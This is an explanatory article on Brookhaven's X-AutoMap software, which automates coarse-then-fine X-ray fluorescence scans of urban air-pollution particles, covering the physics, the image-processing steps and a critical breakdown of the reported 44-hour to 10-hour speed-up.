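# X-AutoMap: automated nanoscale X-ray analysis of air pollution particles at Brookhaven

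## What Brookhaven reported, and how an X-ray microscope maps a pollution sample

X-AutoMap is a program that steers an X-ray microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long island, New York. The microscope measures which chemical elements a sample contains, one tiny spot at a time, and can resolve details a few tens of nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). At that level of detail, even a patch too small to see can take days to scan. With X-AutoMap, the microscope first scans the patch quickly and coarsely. The program then selects the places whose chemistry fits a rule the scientists have written, and the microscope scans only those in fine detail. The developers demonstrated it on particles from city air.

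### The announcement and the paper behind it

Brookhaven National Laboratory announced X-AutoMap on 13 October 2026 in a press release titled *From 44 Hours to 10* (2026). Its main claim is that scanning a sample of urban air pollution took roughly ten hours with X-AutoMap, while a fine scan of the whole area would have taken 44. The area was a square 200 micrometres, or a fifth of a millimetre, on a side.

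Four people wrote up the work. Carlos Deleon, a computer science student at Stony Brook University, came to Brookhaven through a US Department of Energy undergraduate internship and later got a job there. His mentor was Ajith Pattammattel, a chemist who helps run the microscope. Dmitri Gavrilov works at the same facility, the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II). Peggy O'Day is an environmental scientist at the University of California, Merced.

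Deleon started with the graphical interface, according to AZoNano's *Real-Time X-Ray Fluorescence Targeting Accelerates Nanoscale Pollution Particle Characterization* (2026), a reprint of the release. The team then tried the software on old data before connecting it to the live instrument. In the release, Pattammattel said they wanted to put experts' knowledge into a program so that the microscope could find its own targets "without requiring a human to steer the experiment".

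The result Brookhaven reported in October had already appeared in a preprint, posted on 13 November 2025. *Autonomous X-ray Fluorescence Mapping of Chemically Heterogeneous Systems* (Deleon, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2025) gave both headline numbers, "over 44 hours" and "approximately 10 hours". The journal *Advanced Intelligent Discovery* published the work in 2026 under a different title, listed on Pattammattel's staff page at the laboratory, *Ajith Pattammattel*, as "Autonomous X-Ray Fluorescence Mapping for Nanoscale Chemical Speciation of Fine Particulate Matter". The new title focuses on air pollution instead of chemically uneven samples in general, but Pattammattel and O'Day had already published together on pollution in 2021, in a study of the iron in fine particles from Los Angeles.

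Brookhaven National Laboratory's release credits the software with saving time and "improving precision", but the second claim deserves more caution. In the preprint, Deleon and colleagues report no comparison between the program's choices and those of an experienced scientist, and they estimate that the program missed about 20% of the potential features in the sample. A claim of consistency is easier to defend, because the program applies the same written rule to every part of the sample, whereas habits and hunches influence a person who picks particles by eye.

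### Fine particles on a filter

PM2.5 means airborne particles with an aerodynamic diameter of 2.5 micrometres or less. A particle's aerodynamic diameter is the diameter of a sphere with the density of water that would settle through still air at the same speed. Dense particles therefore reach the 2.5-micrometre limit at a smaller actual size. A solid ball of iron oxide, about five times as dense as water, reaches it when its actual diameter is about 1.1 micrometres.

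A PM2.5 sampler pumps air through an inlet with a sharp bend. Heavier particles can't follow the bend and drop out, while lighter ones continue to a filter. Deleon and colleagues used Teflon filters and mounted the samples on silicon windows for the microscope. The carbon and fluorine in Teflon emit X-rays with too little energy to interfere with the signals from the elements of interest. But silicon is also a main ingredient of mineral dust, so a silicon signal can come from a particle or from the window behind it.

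Chemists usually analyse such a filter in bulk, for example by dissolving the particles in acid and measuring how much of each element the solution contains. This works well for totals, but it destroys the information about which elements were in the same particle. A filter that holds separate specks of iron and calcium can give the same totals as one on which every particle contains both. Telling the two apart requires looking at particles one by one, which is why researchers use an X-ray microscope.

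Brookhaven National Laboratory justifies the work on health grounds, linking fine particulate matter to an estimated 7 million premature deaths a year. The World Health Organization uses the same round figure for all air pollution, including household smoke from cooking and heating fires. Its estimate for outdoor air alone was about 4.2 million deaths in 2019, which is more relevant to a sample of city air. Neither figure shows which particles cause the harm.

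### From X-ray beam to elemental map

The microscope identifies elements by X-ray fluorescence (XRF), the X-rays that atoms give off when a beam strikes them. Nanowerk's *Scanning X-Ray Fluorescence (XRF) Microscopy* describes the basic process. An atom absorbs an X-ray photon, a single packet of energy, and loses an electron. The atom then returns to its normal state and emits an X-ray photon with an energy specific to the element.

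Removing one of iron's innermost electrons, for example, takes 7.11 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the unit physicists use for photon energies. The beam in the X-AutoMap experiment had an energy of 12 keV, which is enough to do this. An electron from the next shell out can then drop into the empty place. Removing that second electron from the atom would have taken only 0.71 keV, so the drop releases the difference, 6.40 keV, often as a photon. The energy difference between shells varies from element to element, so a 6.40 keV photon from the sample points to iron, a 3.69 keV photon to calcium and a 1.74 keV photon to silicon.

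The beam energy limits which elements the microscope can detect this way. Copper needs 8.98 keV and chromium 5.99 keV, so 12 keV is enough for both. Lead is a notable gap in pollution research, because the X-rays that analysts normally use to detect it appear only when the beam exceeds 13.0 keV.

Some elements also fluoresce far more readily than others. An atom with a gap in its inner shell can release the spare energy by ejecting another electron instead of emitting an X-ray. About a third of the gaps in iron produce an X-ray, compared with about one in twenty in silicon. Equal amounts of the two elements therefore don't give equally bright signals, and a faint patch in one element's map may hold more material than a bright patch in another's.

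A silicon drift detector sits beside the sample. It is a chip in which each arriving photon frees electric charge in proportion to its energy. Deleon and colleagues used one with four sensing elements, placed at 90 degrees to the beam. Synchrotron X-rays are polarised and few of them scatter in that direction, so the detector picks up fewer scattered X-rays there. It counts the photons at each energy, which gives a spectrum for each point on the sample, with a peak for each element present.

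A computer turns the spectra into an elemental map by assigning each point a brightness for each element and laying the points out in a grid. The careful way to calculate brightness is to fit a model of all the peaks to each spectrum and work out each element's contribution. The quick way is to count every photon that falls within a spectral window, a range of energies assigned to one element. X-AutoMap selects its targets from maps made the quick way. This method can count one element's photons as another's because neighbouring peaks overlap. For example, manganese has a secondary peak at 6.49 keV, close enough to iron's peak at 6.40 keV for some of its photons to fall within iron's window.

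Such a map shows which elements are present but not which compounds they form, so metallic iron and rust look alike. It is also flat, because the beam passes through the particle and signals from everything along its path add up at the same point. Two grains lying one behind the other can therefore look like a single mixed grain.

### The Hard X-ray Nanoprobe

Laboratory X-ray tubes can also produce fluorescence, but concentrating a useful number of photons into a spot tens of nanometres wide requires a far brighter source, such as a synchrotron. In Brookhaven's synchrotron, NSLS-II, electrons circulate at nearly the speed of light in a ring 792 metres around, emitting intense X-rays wherever magnets bend their path. The X-rays supply experimental stations called beamlines, of which 29 are operating and the facility has room for 58.

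X-AutoMap runs on the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe, which has operated since 2015. *Imaging Capabilities, Performance and Applications of the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe Beamline* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a beamline 120 metres long that works at photon energies from 6 to 25 keV. It houses two microscopes in one chamber, which the staff usually fill with helium so the temperature settles faster.

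The two microscopes focus X-rays differently. Glass barely bends X-rays, so an ordinary lens doesn't work. One microscope uses a zone plate, a disc of concentric rings that grow finer towards the edge and diffract the beam to a point. The other uses multilayer Laue lenses, which are stacks of very thin layers. Each lens focuses in only one direction, so two are crossed at right angles to focus the beam to a point. Nazaretski, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Design and performance of an X-ray scanning microscope*, calculated that for a 10-nanometre focus the two lenses must be within a hundredth of a degree of perpendicular. They measured a spot of about 25 by 26 nanometres with a zone plate, and a resolution of about 15 nanometres with the crossed lenses. In later work on the chemical state of elements, which is harder to map than the elements themselves, Pattammattel reports detail finer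 than 50 nanometres with zone plates and finer than 20 with the crossed lenses.

The X-AutoMap preprint does not specify which of the two optics the team used, or the spot size. Yan and colleagues assign the crossed lenses to energies of 12 keV and above, and zone plates to 12 keV and below, for resolutions of 30 to 100 nanometres. The experiment ran at exactly 12 keV, so the beam energy does not identify the optic. The team's most closely spaced measurements were 50 nanometres apart, which would suit a zone plate but does not prove that they used one.

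The beam stays still while piezoelectric motors, which use crystals that change length under a voltage, move the sample through it. These motors are extremely precise but can move the sample only a very short distance. Deleon and colleagues say the microscope can scan at most 25 by 25 micrometres at a time, and they cover larger areas with a mosaic of such tiles.

### Why scanning takes so long

A scanning microscope records one pixel at a time, moving the sample between measurements, whereas a camera records all its pixels at once. The scan time depends on the step size, which is the distance between neighbouring points, and the dwell time, which is how long the detector counts at each point. A square of side L scanned with step size s and dwell time t has (L/s)² points, so measuring it takes (L/s)² × t.

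Halving the step size doubles both the number of points in each row and the number of rows, so the scan takes four times as long. Deleon and colleagues give the example of an area 10 by 10 micrometres scanned at 10-nanometre resolution, which needs a million measurements (1,000 rows of 1,000 points) and takes several hours. At 10 milliseconds a point, the counting alone takes 2.8 hours. The area has room for only sixteen of the largest PM2.5 particles side by side.

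The next table applies the same formula to one full tile. The first row uses the settings of the team's quick survey (the coarse scan), and the third row uses those of its detailed follow-up (the fine scan). The other rows are for comparison. The times include only counting and leave out the time the motors and computers need between scans.

| Step size | Dwell time | Points in a 25 by 25 micrometre tile | Counting time |
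|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nanometres (coarse scan) | 5 milliseconds | 2,500 | 12.5 seconds |
| 100 nanometres | 10 milliseconds | 62,500 | 10 minutes |
| 50 nanometres (fine scan) | 10 milliseconds | 250,000 | 42 minutes |
| 25 nanometres | 10 milliseconds | 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 10 nanometres | 10 milliseconds | 6,250,000 | 17 hours |

A fine scan of a tile takes 200 times as long as a coarse one, because its smaller steps require 100 times as many points and it dwells twice as long on each. A round particle 2.5 micrometres across covers about 20 points of the coarse scan, enough to show that it is there and roughly what it contains. In the fine scan it covers nearly 2,000 points, and its internal structure becomes visible. A particle half a micrometre across covers about one coarse point, or about 80 fine ones.

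The coarse scan may also miss small particles. Its rows are 500 nanometres apart, and the beam can be much narrower than that. If the spot was 100 nanometres wide or less, the scan left at least four fifths of the surface unexamined. A particle that fits between two rows would not appear in the coarse map, however strongly it fluoresces.

Shortening the dwell time is the other obvious way to go faster, but it makes the measurement noisier. Photons arrive at random, so a count of 100 is uncertain by about 10% and a count of 25 by about 20%. Cutting the dwell time to a quarter therefore doubles the relative noise. For a trace element, or for silicon with its low yield, the count at one point can be very small even in an intense beam. Nazaretski and colleagues measured more than a billion photons a second in a spot 50 nanometres square, or about 12 million in 10 milliseconds, but most of them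 pass straight through a particle this thin, and the detector catches only some of the fluorescence that the rest produce. Dwell times have still come down. In 2018 Yan and colleagues gave 20 milliseconds as the minimum for routine fluorescence maps, twice what the X-AutoMap team used for its fine scans.

Scientists at these instruments have long dealt with the problem by hand. They run a coarse scan, pick a few promising spots from the maps and scan those finely. This works, but someone has to be at the controls whenever the coarse scan finishes, and the microscope sits idle while that person chooses the spots.

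Idle time matters because beamtime, the hours of beamline use allotted to an experiment, is scarce. Researchers have to apply for it, and many get none. In the 2024 fiscal year, users asked NSLS-II for about 230,000 hours, 2.6 times the roughly 88,000 it delivered. They submitted more than 3,000 proposals, and a little over 1,100 ran, with an average of about 80 hours each. A 44-hour scan of one pollution sample would use more than half of that average. At the facility's users' meeting in 2026, its director, Elke Arenholz, again pointed to strong interest in beamtime, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Users' Meeting Turns Insights into Impacts*.

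## How the software chooses particles and directs the microscope

X-AutoMap examines the coarse maps and chooses where to scan next, a step that used to leave the microscope idle. On each tile of the mosaic, it runs a coarse scan, searches for particles that fit the rule, and runs fine scans where it finds them. The image-processing methods are old and fairly simple. Deleon and colleagues use no trained model, so the program needs no example particles to learn from, and a scientist can work out why it picked or skipped a given spot.

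They describe the steps in words, though, and leave out most of the settings. Some of those settings decide which particles get through.

### From spectra to maps

A coarse scan of a full tile has 50 rows of 50 points. For each element, the program takes the photon counts from the spectral window that the user has set and saves them as a greyscale image of 50 by 50 pixels.

Spectrum fitting is a more careful method than counting photons in energy windows, and Yin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *MapsTorch*, put it at the core of XRF analysis. NSLS-II has its own fitting package, *PyXRF*, which Li, Yan and colleagues wrote for the facility's fluorescence microscopes, including the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe. Deleon and colleagues don't say why they count photons instead, but the likely reason is speed, since counting takes almost no computing.

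When the program relies on window counts, overlapping peaks can cause errors. Potassium has a secondary peak at 3.59 keV, only 0.1 keV below calcium's main peak. Wood smoke is rich in potassium, so a smoke particle can appear to contain a little calcium, and a rule that requires calcium may select it. This wastes some beamtime but needn't mislead anyone if someone fits the spectra from the fine scan afterwards.

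### Dilation: making small features bigger

The program processes each element's map separately with OpenCV, a free library of computer vision routines. The first operation is dilation, which replaces each pixel with the brightest value in a small neighbourhood around it. Programmers call the neighbourhood a kernel. OpenCV's documentation describes it as a shape, usually a square or a circle, that moves across the image with its centre over each pixel in turn. Ana Huamán, in a tutorial for the library, gives the default as a square of 3 by 3 pixels. If I(x, y) is the brightness of the original pixel, the new brightness with that kernel is

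D(x, y) = the maximum of I(x + i, y + j), where i and j each run over −1, 0 and 1.

Here is an invented corner of an iron map, before and after. It has two bright pixels, with values 9 and 7, and a dim pixel between them.

```
before               after

1  2  1  1  2  1     9  9  9  7  7  2
2  9  2  7  1  1     9  9  9  7  7  2
1  1  3  1  2  1     9  9  9  7  7  2
2  1  1  2  1  1     2  3  3  3  2  2
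1  1  2  1  1  2     2  2  2  2  2  2
```

If the program now counts every pixel above 5 as bright, it finds one solid block of 15 pixels, where before dilation it would have found two isolated ones. Deleon and colleagues use dilation to strengthen faint or broken-up signals so that the later steps can find them.

Dilation "strengthens" a particle only by making it larger. The brightest value in the grid is still 9, so a particle too faint to pass the threshold stays too faint. A particle that lit up a single pixel now covers nine. A single pixel that was bright by chance grows the same way, which is one reason the program needs filters later on.

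Dilation can also merge separate particles into one feature. Each pixel on a coarse map is half a micrometre wide, so a 3 by 3 kernel extends every bright feature by half a micrometre on each side. This merges two grains if the gap between them is no more than two dim pixels, or about a micrometre. Deleon and colleagues do not give their kernel size, and a larger kernel would merge grains across wider gaps.

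### Thresholds and blobs

Thresholding turns every pixel above a set brightness white and every other pixel black. Deleon and colleagues say they used "adaptive" thresholding, which usually compares each pixel with the average of the pixels around it and counts it as bright if it exceeds that average by a set margin. A pixel with a brightness of 60 would pass where its surroundings average 30 and fail where they average 65. This helps when the background varies across a tile. However, they don't give a formula, and elsewhere they refer to "dynamic" thresholding, which could mean setting a separate threshold for each map.

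To find the particles they use an OpenCV routine with the name SimpleBlobDetector. A blob here is a patch of connected pixels that stands out from its surroundings. The routine doesn't rely on one threshold. According to OpenCV's *cv::SimpleBlobDetector Class Reference*, it works in four steps:

1. It applies a series of evenly spaced thresholds, which gives several black-and-white versions of the same map.
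2. It finds the connected patches in each version and calculates their centres.
3. It compares the centres across versions and groups those that lie close together. Each group counts as one blob.
4. It works out a final centre and radius for each group.

If a map's brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the thresholds are 60, 100, 140 and 180, a particle that peaks at 200 shows up in all four versions, with its centre in nearly the same place each time, while a particle that peaks at 90 shows up only once. ROS, a collection of open-source robotics software, includes a blob detector with the same parameter names. Its code drops any group with fewer centres than a set minimum, so a minimum of two would remove the particle that peaks at 90. For each remaining group, the code averages the centres, giving more weight to those with higher confidence, and takes the radius from the middle of the group.

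It isn't clear how this fits with adaptive thresholding. If the program first converts the map to pure black and white, all four thresholds give the same picture, so the requirement to appear more than once removes nothing.

The user can also switch on filters, and the routine discards every blob that fails one of them. OpenCV lists five:

| Filter | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Whether the centre is light or dark in the black-and-white image | 255 selects light blobs, 0 dark ones |
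| Area | Size in pixels, between a minimum and a maximum | |
| Circularity | 4π × area ÷ perimeter² | 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square |
| Inertia ratio | How stretched the blob is | 1 for a circle, near 0 for a line |
| Convexity | Area ÷ area of the convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched round the blob | 1 for a disc, lower for a crescent |

The default settings suit dark, round blobs. Particles appear bright on an elemental map, so the team must have either changed at least the colour setting or inverted the maps.

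The minimum area probably matters most. OpenCV measures the area inside a line drawn through the centres of a blob's outermost pixels, so a single pixel has an area of zero and a 3 by 3 block has an area of 4. Without dilation, the detector would drop every particle that lit up only one pixel. The default minimum is 25, which on a coarse map would remove all but the largest PM2.5 particles even after dilation. The team presumably lowered it, but they do not give the value or say whether they used the shape filters. Shape filters would be risky here because, at half a micrometre per pixel, a small particle's outline depends more on the pixel grid than on the particle's actual shape.

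### Boxes and rules

The program next draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each blob. Deleon and colleagues call the boxes "standardized" and tie them to the scan resolution, but give no formula. If the program uses only the centre and radius that the detector returns, every box is a square, and the ends of a long, thin particle can stick out. The detector can also return full outlines, which would allow a closer fit.

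After processing each element separately, the program combines the results with a selection rule, a logical condition built from AND and NOT. Examples are "Fe AND Cr" (iron and chromium) and "Cr NOT Si" (chromium without silicon). The program applies the rule by checking whether boxes from different maps fall in the same place. Deleon and colleagues call the method "correlative", though their description doesn't involve a correlation coefficient. For the city air sample, they used the iron, calcium and silicon maps and prioritized regions with iron and calcium but no silicon, which they regard as likely products of human activity.

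They don't define "the same place" any further. The simplest test is whether two boxes share any area at all. In that case they must overlap both across and up the tile:

- the larger of the two left edges is less than the smaller of the two right edges, and
- the larger of the two bottom edges is less than the smaller of the two top edges.

With the simple overlap test, the rule "iron and calcium but not silicon" keeps an iron box and a calcium box if they overlap each other and no silicon box overlaps either of them. A stricter program might require the boxes to share half their area, or their centres to lie within a certain distance of each other.

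An invented tile illustrates the rule. The table gives each box's horizontal and then vertical extent, in micrometres from the tile's lower left corner. The boxes include the half-micrometre margin that a 3 by 3 dilation adds.

| Invented particle | Iron box | Calcium box | Silicon box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed grain | 3–5, 4–6 | 3.5–5.5, 4–6 | none | Scan |
| Dust grain | 10–12, 5–7 | 10–12, 5.5–7.5 | 10.5–12.5, 5–7 | Skip |
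| Iron grain | 18–19.5, 4–5.5 | none | none | Skip |
| Two neighbouring grains | 6–8, 14–16 | 7.5–9.5, 15.5–17.5 | none | Scan |
| Grain on a silicon patch | 15–17, 14–16 | 15–17, 14–16 | 13–20, 12–19 | Skip |
| Grain on the tile's right edge | 23.5–25, 9–11 | none in this tile | none | Skip |

The mixed grain is the easy case, with iron and calcium boxes that overlap from 3.5 to 5 across and from 4 to 6 up, and no silicon box nearby. The program merges the two boxes into the smallest rectangle that holds both, 3 to 5.5 across and 4 to 6 up. This rectangle is a region of interest, a place for a fine scan. At 50-nanometre steps, the scan needs 50 columns and 40 rows, or 2,000 points. At 10 milliseconds a point, the counting takes 20 seconds.

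The dust grain also has overlapping iron and calcium boxes, but the program skips it because a silicon box overlaps both. The rule is meant to exclude mineral dust, much of which contains all three elements. The program also skips the iron grain because it has no calcium box.

The results from the real city air sample are harder to reconcile with the rule. Some particles in the fine scans that Deleon and colleagues show contain iron, calcium and silicon together, and a strict "not silicon" condition should have excluded them. Perhaps the team also ran other rules, or used this one only to decide what to scan first, as their word "prioritized" might suggest. The coarse scan may also have missed the silicon, which fluoresces weakly. A particle whose silicon signal is too faint to produce a box passes the test as if it contained none.

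### Three harder cases

The two neighbouring grains in the table, one iron and the other calcium, pass the rule although neither contains both elements. Each is a micrometre across, and the gap between them is about 1.1 micrometres. They pass because the program tests whether the boxes around the grains overlap, and these boxes overlap at one corner, in a square half a micrometre wide. A box around a round grain has empty corners even before dilation adds its margin.

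Merging two separate grains into one region wastes fairly little time. The merged region is 3.5 by 3.5 micrometres and takes 49 seconds to count, and the fine map then shows the two grains separately. Deleon and colleagues did find many-element groups of this kind, with iron hotspots beside areas rich in calcium and silicon, and they treat them as a result in their own right. Overlapping boxes could plausibly explain why the software selected such groups, but only the fine map can show whether two elements share a particle.

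Merging boxes also adds area to the fine scan. The neighbours' two boxes cover 7.75 square micrometres between them, while the rectangle around both covers 12.25, so more than a third of the scanned area lies outside either box. Deleon and colleagues say that the program uses clustering to merge overlapping boxes but don't name the method. If it keeps merging until no boxes overlap, it could turn a chain of small boxes on a crowded filter into one very large region, and most of the time saving would be lost.

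The order of the steps can change the result too. In one passage, Deleon and colleagues apply the rule to the boxes and then merge them. In their diagram, the program first merges boxes from all the maps and then chooses targets from the clusters. Suppose the invented tile also held a tiny silicon grain, with a box from 8.5 to 10 across and from 13.5 to 15 up. The grain's box would touch neither neighbour's box, so the pair would still pass if the program applied the rule first. But it would fall inside the rectangle that encloses the pair, so a program that merged first and then rejected any region containing silicon would skip them.

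A silicon-rich background is a bigger problem because it can hide a particle that fits the rule. In the table, the grain on a silicon patch contains iron and calcium but no silicon. The silicon comes from material around or behind the grain, perhaps a flake of dust. The flat map can't separate that material from the grain, and the silicon box covers the grain, so the program skips it.

The team mounted its samples on silicon windows, so the silicon rule could veto particles anywhere on the map, depending on how even the background is. If the silicon layer is perfectly uniform, a threshold that looks for pixels brighter than their surroundings finds nothing in it, and the rule works as intended. With one fixed threshold for the whole map, the same layer could turn entirely white. The detector would then either discard it as too large or, if the maximum area allowed it, draw a box round the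 whole tile and veto every particle on it. Deleon and colleagues report that their rules suppressed areas dominated by silicon background while still catching relevant particles, so this extreme case evidently did not arise. They do not say how many particles were lost over uneven patches.

False matches are therefore easier to catch with AND than with NOT. A false match on AND wastes a minute or so of beamtime, but the fine scan exposes it. After a false match on NOT there is no fine scan, so someone would have to go back to the coarse maps to notice the error.

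The last case is the grain on the tile's right edge, which has its iron in this tile and its calcium in the next. The program analyses each tile as soon as its coarse scan ends, so it never finds the two elements together and skips the grain both times. A grain with both elements on each side of the edge would get two fine scans, one per tile, which someone could later mistake for two particles.

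If the tiles meet without overlapping, a particle of width d in tiles of width L crosses an edge with probability 1 − (1 − d/L)². In 25-micrometre tiles, that is 19% for a particle 2.5 micrometres wide and about 8% for one a micrometre wide. The software would miss only some of these particles, since many have the same elements on both sides of the edge. A small overlap between tiles would remove most of the problem, but Deleon and colleagues describe the tiles as adjacent and mention no overlap.

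The researchers report that they first made a coarse mosaic of the whole 200 by 200 micrometre area. In their description of the method, however, the microscope finishes the fine scans on one tile before it starts the coarse scan of the next. Joining the coarse maps before looking for particles would remove the edges between tiles, but according to the same description, the program searches each tile separately.

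### From a box to a moving sample

After choosing regions, X-AutoMap uses the beamline's existing software to make the microscope scan them without an operator.

The lowest layer is EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, a toolkit that many accelerators and telescopes run on. It names each live value in the equipment, such as a motor's position or a detector's state. Any program on the network with permission can read or change these values, called process variables, or ask for an alert when one changes. Bluesky, the layer above EPICS, is a set of Python tools for running experiments. A scientist writes a measurement as a plan (move here, count for this long, record the result), and Bluesky passes the commands to the equipment. The Bluesky Queue Server keeps a list of plans and runs them in order.

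A plan for the coarse scan of one tile enters the queue from an interactive Python session, and the microscope runs it. When the scan finishes, a process variable changes. X-AutoMap monitors this variable, and the change starts the detection step, in which the program makes the maps, finds the blobs, draws the boxes and applies the rule.

The program then converts each region from pixels to motor positions. The mixed grain's region starts at the seventh pixel from the left, which is 3 micrometres into the tile, so the program adds 3 micrometres to the position of the tile's left edge. It writes the positions, scan size, detector settings and descriptive information to a JSON file, a plain text format for named values that both people and programs can read. The file goes to the Queue Server, which starts the fine scans. These are fly scans, in which the sample moves continuously while the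 detector records.

The fine scans depend on the sample not having moved since the coarse scan. A shift of half a micrometre would move a small grain to the edge of its region or out of it. Dilation adds a margin that gives some protection, and the short delay between scans also helps. Deleon and colleagues describe no separate check for drift. They report that the cycle from the end of the coarse scan to the fine scan typically took less than a minute. This must mean the start of fine scanning, because a single region the size of the neighbouring grains' takes 49 seconds to scan.

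When the last fine scan on a tile is done, the microscope moves to the next tile and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition. The user can set this as a target area, a total scan time or a number of regions. The team used a target area for the city air sample. That was the sensible choice for a survey, because with either of the other conditions the program could use up its time or its quota of regions in one corner of a crowded filter and never reach the rest.

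Deleon and colleagues call the system "closed-loop" because each coarse scan determines the fine scans that follow. As they describe it, however, the results of a fine scan don't change how the program treats the next tile. If the first twenty regions all turn out to be windblown soil, the program treats the twenty-first the same way unless a person steps in. The team plans to add statistical models that adjust the sampling from tile to tile.

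### What people still decide

Brookhaven National Laboratory presents X-AutoMap as a remedy for the bias of picking particles by hand. The software still depends on someone's experience, but that person has to write down how to choose the particles before the scan.

The user chooses the elements and their spectral windows, the brightness and area thresholds, the selection rule, the step size and dwell time of both scans, the area and the stopping condition. Deleon and colleagues also found copper and chromium in the city air sample, but the rule they describe uses only iron, calcium and silicon, so a speck of pure copper would get no fine scan, however bright it was. EcoPortal's *Científicos de Brookhaven desarrollan herramienta para optimizar el análisis de partículas contaminantes* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, lists among the system's limits that it detects only the kinds of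 particle that a user has specified and misses new compounds. Elements outside the rule still appear in the fine scans of regions that the program picks for other reasons, because the detector records the full spectrum at every point.

A graphical interface helps the user choose settings by drawing the proposed regions over the elemental maps. The user can raise a threshold or change the rule and see which boxes appear or disappear before committing any beamtime. After the scans, the interface stitches the coarse and fine maps together and shows the regions the program selected. This combined map is also the easiest way to spot what the program missed. In one such image, Deleon and colleagues mark the selected regions and some representative features the program skipped.

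The program can run unattended, and the team ran it overnight. Users can also change the settings during a run and queue revised plans, which the team found useful when moving between parts of a sample with different signal strengths. However, changing the settings can make the results less consistent. If someone lowers the iron threshold halfway across a filter, the second half will seem to have more iron particles than the first, even if the two halves are alike. X-AutoMap saves the scan settings and the regions it detects, so a careful analyst could trace such a change. For a study that compares different places or days, it would be safer to keep the same settings throughout.

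### Tuning on old data, and the public code

AZoNano reports that Deleon adapted the beamline's existing code into an automated workflow. The team chose many of the settings during trials on archived maps, where a bad choice wastes no beamtime. They tried several detection algorithms and picked SimpleBlobDetector because it handled noise well and had many adjustable parameters. They found that dilation and thresholding were critical for the city air data, whose particles were scattered and uneven.

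X-AutoMap gives no scores for the rejected algorithms, so a reader can't tell how close they came to the chosen one. It also reports that the selection of regions held up over a range of settings, but doesn't give the range. A simple test would be to vary the kernel, the thresholds and the minimum area on one set of coarse maps and count how many regions stay the same.

Other people could run that test, at least in part, because the code is public. Deleon's repository on GitHub, a site for sharing software, contains the detection steps, the rules, the interface and the code that communicates with the queue. Staff at a beamline that already uses Bluesky could adopt most of it. Staff at a beamline with a different control system could still use the detection steps and the rules, which work on ordinary image files, but would have to write their own code to connect to the motors.

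## What the fall from 44 hours to 10 measures

The 44-hour figure is calculated. Deleon and colleagues write that a uniform fine scan of the whole area "would require" over 44 hours of beamtime. The area was a square 200 micrometres on a side. At 50-nanometre steps, it contains 4,000 rows of 4,000 points, or 16 million points. Measuring each for 10 milliseconds would take 160,000 seconds, or 44.4 hours. The team doesn't report running such a scan or timing a person doing the job.

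The match is so close that the figure can include almost nothing but counting time. A real uniform scan would also have to move between 64 tiles and reverse the sample's direction at the end of every row. Each tile has 500 rows at this step size, so the whole area has 32,000. If each turn took half a second (an invented figure), the turns would add 4.4 hours. A real uniform scan would therefore probably take longer than 44 hours, and in this respect the comparison slightly understates the time X-AutoMap saves.

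### Manual work and the 500 particles

News coverage described the 44 hours differently. In October, EcoPortal reported that the system could automatically examine up to 500 particles, which would normally take about 44 hours of manual data collection at the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe. It said the scan took about ten hours, a productivity gain of slightly more than four times. A second EcoPortal report, *Brookhaven desarrolla una tecnología de rayos X que acelera la identificación* (2026), compared ten hours for about 500 particles with 44 hours by "manual methods".

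Brookhaven National Laboratory's release opens by describing scientists who have to find and scan thousands of particles by hand, often over several days. A reader who then sees the 44-hour figure will probably assume it is the time a person needs to do this work.

The published settings support the preprint's version. The area, step size and dwell time alone give 44.4 hours for a uniform scan. Manual work on 500 particles would take as long if each particle took 5 minutes and 20 seconds. It could be that slow, since a fine scan of a square 3.5 micrometres on a side takes 49 seconds, which would leave four and a half minutes to find the next particle and set up its scan. But it would be quite a coincidence if the two totals matched. More likely, someone summarising the work attached the calculated figure to a description of the manual method.

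The figure of 500 particles may still be right. Deleon and colleagues give no particle count in the preprint, but 500 would fit the run they describe. That would be about eight particles per tile and 72 seconds per particle, including its share of the coarse scan. Seventy seconds of counting covers a square 4.2 micrometres on a side, enough for a large PM2.5 particle with some margin, or for a small cluster. "Up to 500" could also mean what the system can handle in a session, and one region can contain several particles, so 500 isn't necessarily the number of fine scans.

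### Where the ten hours went

Deleon and colleagues don't break down the ten hours, and they describe the figure in two ways. In the abstract it is "high-resolution acquisition time", which would exclude the coarse scan, and in the results it is total scan time. The difference is small, because the coarse scan's 160,000 points, at 5 milliseconds each, take only 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Ten hours over 64 tiles is 9.4 minutes a tile. This agrees with the preprint's figure for the full cycle on one tile, from coarse scan to fine scans, which is typically under ten minutes, depending on how many regions the program finds. A uniform fine scan of the same tile would take 42 minutes.

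The ten hours also limit how much of the sample the microscope could have scanned finely. Subtracting the coarse scan leaves 35,200 seconds. If the detector had spent all of that time counting, at 10 milliseconds a point, it would have measured 3.52 million points, or 22% of the area.

The real share must be lower, because moving and processing took some of that time. A full minute between the coarse and fine scans on each tile, more than the program typically needed, would take 64 minutes in total and lower the limit to just under 20%. If there were also 500 regions and each took another ten seconds to set up (again an invented figure), the share would drop to about 16%.

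The time spent turning at the end of each row could matter more. A half-second turn would add a tenth to a row across a full tile, which takes 5 seconds at the fine settings, but it would double the time for a row across a region 2.5 micrometres wide, which takes half a second. If turns are that slow, the microscope may have covered little more than a tenth of the area.

Much of the area it did cover was probably background. If the program dilates the coarse map with a 3 by 3 kernel, a round particle one micrometre across gets a box of 4 square micrometres, while the particle covers only about 0.8. If particles of that size filled 4% of the surface, the microscope could end up scanning 20% of it.

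### A formula for the speed-up

The same reasoning gives a formula for other samples. Let A be the area, with step size s and dwell time t, and let the subscripts f and c mark the fine and coarse scans. A uniform fine scan takes

U = (A / s_f²) × t_f

With selection, the microscope makes a coarse scan of everything and a fine scan of a fraction p of the area. It also spends some time H on moving, processing and setting up. The total is

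X = p × U + (A / s_c²) × t_c + H

Dividing U by X gives

speed-up = 1 / (p + c + h)

where c is the cost of the coarse scan and h is the overhead, each as a fraction of U. The area cancels out of c, which is (s_f / s_c)² × (t_c / t_f). At the team's settings this is 1/100 × 1/2, or 0.005. The coarse scan is so cheap that it would cap the speed-up only at 200. In the reported run, p + c + h must add up to 10 / 44.4, or 0.225, which gives a speed-up of 4.4.

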